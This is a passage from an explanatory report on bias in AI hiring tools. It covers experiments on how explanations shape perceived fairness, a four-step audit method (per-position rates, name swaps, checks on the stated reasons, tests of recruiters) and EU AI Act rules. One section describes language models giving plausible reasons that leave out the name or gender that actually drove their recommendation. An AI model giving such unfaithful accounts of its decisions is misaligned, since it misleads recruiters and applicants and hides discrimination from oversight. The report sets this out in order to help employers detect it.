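The comparison between women and men also came before participants saw any explanation, so it can't show whether explanations affect the two groups differently. All participants then saw how much each characteristic had affected the recommendation, and the average fairness rating rose from 4.52 to 4.93. Since nobody rated the system a second time without an explanation, some of this increase may have come from rating it again.

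### Discrimination by an algorithm or by a person

In most of these studies, people preferred human decision-makers. But they may judge an algorithm more leniently than a human when they know that a decision was discriminatory. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested this in eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. People felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, and were less likely to hold the organisation responsible.

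Bigman and colleagues attribute this to perceived motive. People are less inclined to think that an algorithm is prejudiced against women than to think that a recruiter is. In one of the studies, outrage increased when the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexism, which gave people someone to blame who might have a sexist motive.

Participants were also less likely to consider the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, though their opinion doesn't predict what a court would decide. Companies received less praise when an algorithm, rather than their employees, had reduced gender inequality.

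Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that people are less likely to see an unequal result as biased when an algorithm made the decisions. Using an algorithm could therefore protect an employer in two ways, because fewer people recognise the discrimination and those who do are less angry.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) contradicts the proposed reason for the lower outrage. Across four studies, its 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was *more* motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. This was a conference poster and gives few details. One of its three authors also led the outrage research, so a difference between research groups probably doesn't explain the conflict.

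These studies compare an algorithm with a human who does the same thing, so they measure the effect of the source. Measuring the effect of an explanation requires comparing explained and unexplained decisions from the same source. In Kuhl and Bush's and Goyal and colleagues' experiments on biased recommendations, the advice always came from an AI. Any leniency towards algorithms therefore applied equally to the groups with and without explanations and can't account for the difference between them.

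Malin and colleagues varied both who made the decision and whether a reason was given. People rated the AI's decision 0.32 points less fair than the human's when no reason was given, but the difference shrank to 0.05 with a reason. An employer who replaced unexplained human rejections with explained AI ones would see no change in the average outcome rating (2.18 for both), because the benefit of the reason would cancel out the penalty for using an AI.

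The two effects might also combine differently when the reason is discriminatory. "Because you are a woman" reveals a prejudice if a recruiter says it, but from an algorithm it might seem like a faulty rule. Lima and colleagues found that naming gender increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI, which fits this idea. To test it, researchers would need to attribute the same discriminatory decision to an algorithm and to a human, and present each version with and without the reason.

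### Which results apply to biased recommendations

The findings on rejection letters and promises of blindness apply to applicants who don't know that a tool is biased. The Austrian participants could judge only from their interview and the letter. If the AI in the story had secretly marked down women, the story and the letter could have been identical, and participants would have given the same ratings. For these applicants, a respectable reason probably makes a biased rejection seem fairer, in line with the legitimacy prediction.

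These findings don't apply to people who know about the bias. The research on outrage doesn't fill that gap, because it compares sources rather than reasons. The findings also don't show what a reviewer would do. A reviewer can compare many candidates and must make a decision, and as the biography experiment showed, a one-point difference in perceived fairness may come with only a few more overrides.

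The gap between how informed HR managers felt and how well they understood probably also applies to biased tools, since it doesn't depend on whether the ranking is fair. The ratings of explanation styles are harder to apply to biased tools. People judged one candidate at a time, and they may have rated certification highly because an audit sounded reassuring. It is unknown whether certification would still reassure people after they learned that the audited tool was biased.

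Adding a second step to the Austrian study could show how applicants react when they learn that the tool is biased. All participants would receive a rejection, half of them with a job-related reason. They would rate its fairness, learn that the tool usually passes over women in favour of equally qualified men, and then rate the rejection again. If those who had read a reason still rated it as fairer than the others did, the reason would have protected the employer even after participants learned of the bias. If they rated it as less fair, they may have felt that the employer had deceived them.

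## How to check whether a hiring tool's explanations hide bias

A fair tool and a biased one can both show "stronger references", so an employer can't find a hidden bias by reading explanations alone. The employer also has to see what the tool does when a candidate's group changes. An employer or auditor can check this in four steps:

1. For each position, compare how often the tool recommends people from each group.
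2. Change only the name, or another sign of the candidate's group, and see whether the recommendation changes.
3. Read the explanations for the recommendations that changed.
4. Give recruiters the recommendations with and without explanations, and compare their decisions.

### Compare recommendation rates for each position

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants had played online games, made by the vendor pymetrics, that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model then recommended some of the applicants.

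US regulators use the 80% guideline from the loan experiment, also called the four-fifths rule, to help decide whether a difference between groups deserves investigation. They look more closely if the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the most selected group's rate, is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. With all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable.

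But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed. If the models for the failing positions had recommended every group at the highest group's rate, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

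Pooling can hide such gaps because they cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Here it is with invented figures:

| Invented figures | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
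|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 140 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.40 |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.00 |

To test whether a difference is significant, Bommasani and colleagues calculate

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where the *s*'s are the two groups' selection rates, the *n*'s are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. A value beyond ±1.96 counts as significant. The finance job gives −4.1. With only 20 applicants per group, the same rates would give −1.3, so a small employer can have a serious gap and never reach significance. An employer with hundreds of positions has the opposite problem, because some will fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would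 have failed for Black applicants.

New York City's required bias audits may miss such gaps. The city's guidance describes audits that use a vendor's data from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it doesn't address the difference between pooled and per-position ratios.

Employers often don't know which group an applicant belongs to. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for 60% of applicants. Data on ethnicity has special protection in the EU, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now gives employers using high-risk AI a legal basis for processing it to detect bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Gender is easier to estimate. The Danish job portal Jobindex stopped asking for it in 2021, so *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* inferred it from first names. In a test, the method could classify 94.5% of people and was almost always right about those it classified,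 though it may work less well for names from other cultures.

The employer should also record who gets an interview and who gets the job, because testing the tool alone doesn't measure the outcomes of the process around it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment for this reason.

A gap in recommendation rates doesn't prove that the tool is biased in the sense used here, because the groups may differ in their qualifications. The next step is to hold qualifications fixed.

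### Swap the names

Suppose an employer takes 200 CVs and submits each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. These figures are invented, like the later ones about the same 200 CVs. Swapping the names changes 30 recommendations:

| Invented figures | Recommended with a woman's name | Rejected with a woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended with a man's name** | 76 | 24 |
| **Rejected with a man's name** | 6 | 94 |

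The tool recommends 100 CVs with a man's name and 82 with a woman's. The impact ratio is 0.82, so the tool would pass the four-fifths rule, even though the CVs are identical apart from the name.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If the name made no systematic difference, about half of the 30 changes would favour the man, and a split of 24 to 6 or more extreme would happen by chance about once in 700 tests. A split of 15 to 15 would suggest that the tool is erratic and harms men and women about equally often.

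The employer should also test how erratic the tool is by submitting the same CV twice unchanged and by swapping one man's name for another's. If these controls also change nearly 30 recommendations, the tool is reacting to almost any edit. Using several names for each group reduces the risk that one unusual name produces the result. If the tool compares two candidates directly, the employer should also reverse their order, as Tan and colleagues did, because language models can favour whichever CV comes first.

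The tool may still be biased even if no recommendation changes. If you test 200 CVs and see no changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5%. The tool may also rely on proxies. The pymetrics models scored game results, not names, so swapping names would have changed nothing, even though the first step revealed large gaps.

An employer can test for proxies as Tan and colleagues did, by adding personal details to anonymised CVs. One version might mention building custom PCs and another baking pastries. Before using such details, the researchers checked that they signalled the intended group. The model Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone.

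An employer who copies this method should choose details that don't matter for the job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, could be a fair reason to prefer someone for an engineering post. Tan and colleagues therefore also tested CVs that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that didn't require any particular language. The version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four models they tested this way.

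### See whether the explanations admit it

Suppose the tool explains each of the 30 changed recommendations without mentioning the candidate's name or gender. For example, it gives "limited leadership experience" as the reason for rejecting Anna, after recommending Peter with exactly the same experience.

If the controls changed few recommendations, the explanations are unfaithful at least by omission, because they leave out something that helped decide the outcome. A recruiter who saw only Anna's CV and the reason for her rejection could not discover the bias.

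Leadership experience may still have played a part. Anna's short experience may have brought her close to rejection, and her name may then have been enough to get her rejected. The employer can test this by adding leadership experience to her CV. If the tool still rejects her, the stated reason was probably not why it rejected her before. If it now recommends her, the stated reason was part of why. Kuhl and Bush's counterfactual explanations would have failed this test for every mixed pair.

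The example also doesn't show that the other 170 recommendations were unbiased. A woman's name may have lowered some scores without pushing them below the threshold, so the employer should compare the scores too if the tool provides them. The employer also can't tell from the swap which of the two recommendations was right. Peter's CV may have been too weak to recommend, in which case the mistake was recommending him rather than rejecting Anna.

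Two people should read the explanations independently, without knowing which name was on the original CV, and mark whether each one gives the candidate's group or a likely proxy as a reason. Searching for words such as "woman" isn't enough. "Gender played no role in this assessment" contains the word "gender" but doesn't give it as a reason, while "has had a career break" may point to a proxy without mentioning gender. The readers should then compare the two explanations for each CV. One might call three years of leadership "solid" for Peter and the other "limited" for Anna. The contradiction is obvious when the explanations are side by side, but a recruiter would normally see only one.

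### Reasons written by language models

A language model writes a reason by producing words that are likely to follow from the CV, the job advert and its instructions. It may write "limited leadership experience" because the phrase is common in rejections. Even if that is true of the candidate, nothing in this process ensures that it influenced the decision.

If the model writes its reason after its recommendation, it is justifying a decision it has already stated. Asking for the reason first doesn't solve the problem, because the candidate's name can affect which strengths and weaknesses the model mentions. Tan and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which models' step-by-step reasoning rationalised biased answers without revealing what had caused them. Arcuschin and colleagues found that written reasoning rarely mentioned gender or race, even when these shifted interview rates, which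 suggests that the same thing happens in hiring.

Tan and colleagues tested whether asking for a reason changes the recommendations by having the models write two or three sentences of explanation before deciding. With explanations, the average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points when the models compared two CVs, and from 6.3 to 7.2 points when they scored CVs one at a time.

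These increases are small, and some models became less biased. None of the tests for a consistent direction of change across models was significant. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that providing reasons makes models more biased, but it gives employers no grounds to rely on reasons to reduce bias. If recruiters will use the tool with explanations switched on, an employer should run the name swap that way too.

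The best-known hiring experiments from 2025 don't show how recruiters respond to such reasons. Wilson and colleagues gave participants no reasons, and Kuhl and Bush used short sentences built from a template. A fluent paragraph that cites details from the candidate's own CV could well be more persuasive than either, so an employer needs to test it with the people who will read it.

### Test recruiters with and without the explanations

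The employer should randomly assign recruiters to see the tool's recommendations with or without explanations. No recruiter should see both versions of the same CV. The test also needs the unbiased groups described earlier, to separate the effect of explanations on biased advice from their general effect.

Before the test, experienced recruiters who won't take part should judge the CVs with names and other signs of gender removed. Without their judgments as a standard, the employer can't tell whether the overrides it counts are corrective or detrimental.

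The results for the 200 CVs might look like this:

| Invented figures | Tool alone | Recruiters, no explanation | Recruiters, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs with a man's name invited | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| CVs with a woman's name invited | 41% | 45% | 42% |
| Outcome gap | 9 points | 4 points | 8 points |

Recruiters remove more than half of the tool's bias when they don't see its explanations, but almost none when they do. The employer should then withhold the explanations or replace the tool, even if recruiters prefer the version with them.

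Detecting this 4-point difference across all the CVs would take about 4,900 decisions for each combination of name and explanation, by the earlier sample-size formula. Few employers could collect that many. But if recruiters treat men and women alike on the 170 CVs whose recommendation didn't change, the whole difference comes from the other 30, and is about 27 points among them. Detecting 27 points takes only about 110 decisions per combination, or more if each recruiter makes several. The test should therefore use mostly CVs whose recommendation changed, with enough others to disguise its purpose. The resulting gap will be much larger than the gap among ordinary applicants.

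An employer can measure the gender gap at each stage of real recruiters' work by recording what they do, as the Danish field study *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* did. Among the candidates the AI recommended, the ratio of women's chances to men's was 0.65 for having their summaries seen by recruiters, 0.74 for being clicked on, and 0.79 for being contacted. The ratio reached 0.88 in the searches recruiters made after looking at the recommendations.

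It is less clear that recruiters did better with the AI than without it. The study reports a significant difference between the two overall ratios given earlier, 0.85 and 0.81, but it puts that difference at 0.063, while its own averages differ by only 0.041.

These averages hide large differences between occupations, as pooled figures did for pymetrics. Among contacted candidates, the ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications and 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. Men had the advantage in 85% of the 87 job categories.

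The Danish study didn't test explanations. A job portal could test them by showing recruiters the reasons for its recommendations on randomly chosen vacancies only, then recording which candidates they view, click on and contact across all vacancies. This would test explanations in ordinary work, where recruiters are busy and don't know that anyone is interested in bias.

### Whether people can read the results

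An audit helps only if the people who receive it understand it. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. Participants used FairAware, a dashboard that showed how a job-matching algorithm treated different groups on four fairness measures. The researchers created data on 10,000 fictional candidates, with biases involving age, gender and language fluency.

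Participants chose an attribute, such as age, and named the group that the algorithm treated worst. Forty-two of the 70 got it right. Most of the others gave vague answers, such as "gender" instead of "women", and only four clearly named the wrong group.

This was an easy test. The dashboard showed a fairness score for each group, and its home page highlighted the three groups with the worst results, so participants didn't have to find a bias hidden behind plausible explanations. The result is more relevant to the first step of the audit, where someone has already calculated the rates, than to the third.

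People who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that more time would help, because careful people may take longer. People who understood the measures better were no more likely to succeed. HR employees did no better than job seekers, and years of HR experience made no difference.

Participants scored low on a test of how the fairness measures worked, with a median of 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Their confidence in their understanding correlated only weakly with these scores (0.26) and more strongly with their existing familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). An employer who asks HR staff to review an audit should therefore check their understanding with a few factual questions, such as "Does an impact ratio of 0.6 mean that the group does better or worse?"

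Verheyden and colleagues argue that a confident user who has read such a dashboard once, without understanding its measures, doesn't provide the meaningful human oversight that EU law expects.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight and explanations in separate articles. Article 14 covers the oversight of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 14(4) requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' capacities and limitations, detect problems, and remain aware of automation bias (text reprinted by DATUREX GmbH).

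Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness is a modest goal, because people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment still moved towards recommendations they thought were poor. Testing recruiters' decisions, as in the fourth step, gives an employer much better evidence of whether oversight works than recruiters' awareness does.

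According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a job applicant can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from an employer that bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

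The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The GDPR rule mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 matters most when a recruiter makes the final decision with advice from an AI.

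Article 86 doesn't set out a test for whether an explanation is faithful. In the invented example, the employer might tell Anna that a tool had assessed her CV and that the recruiter rejected her for limited leadership experience. The recruiter might sincerely believe this because the same reason appeared on the screen. The courts would have to decide whether this answer is "meaningful", but an employer who had swapped the names would know that it left out something important.

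The main rules for high-risk hiring tools, including Article 14, don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The rules for systems used in employment now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

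The GDPR already applies, but it is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, outside the postponed sections of Chapter III, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. Employers should get legal advice before assuming that applicants can't use this right until December 2027.
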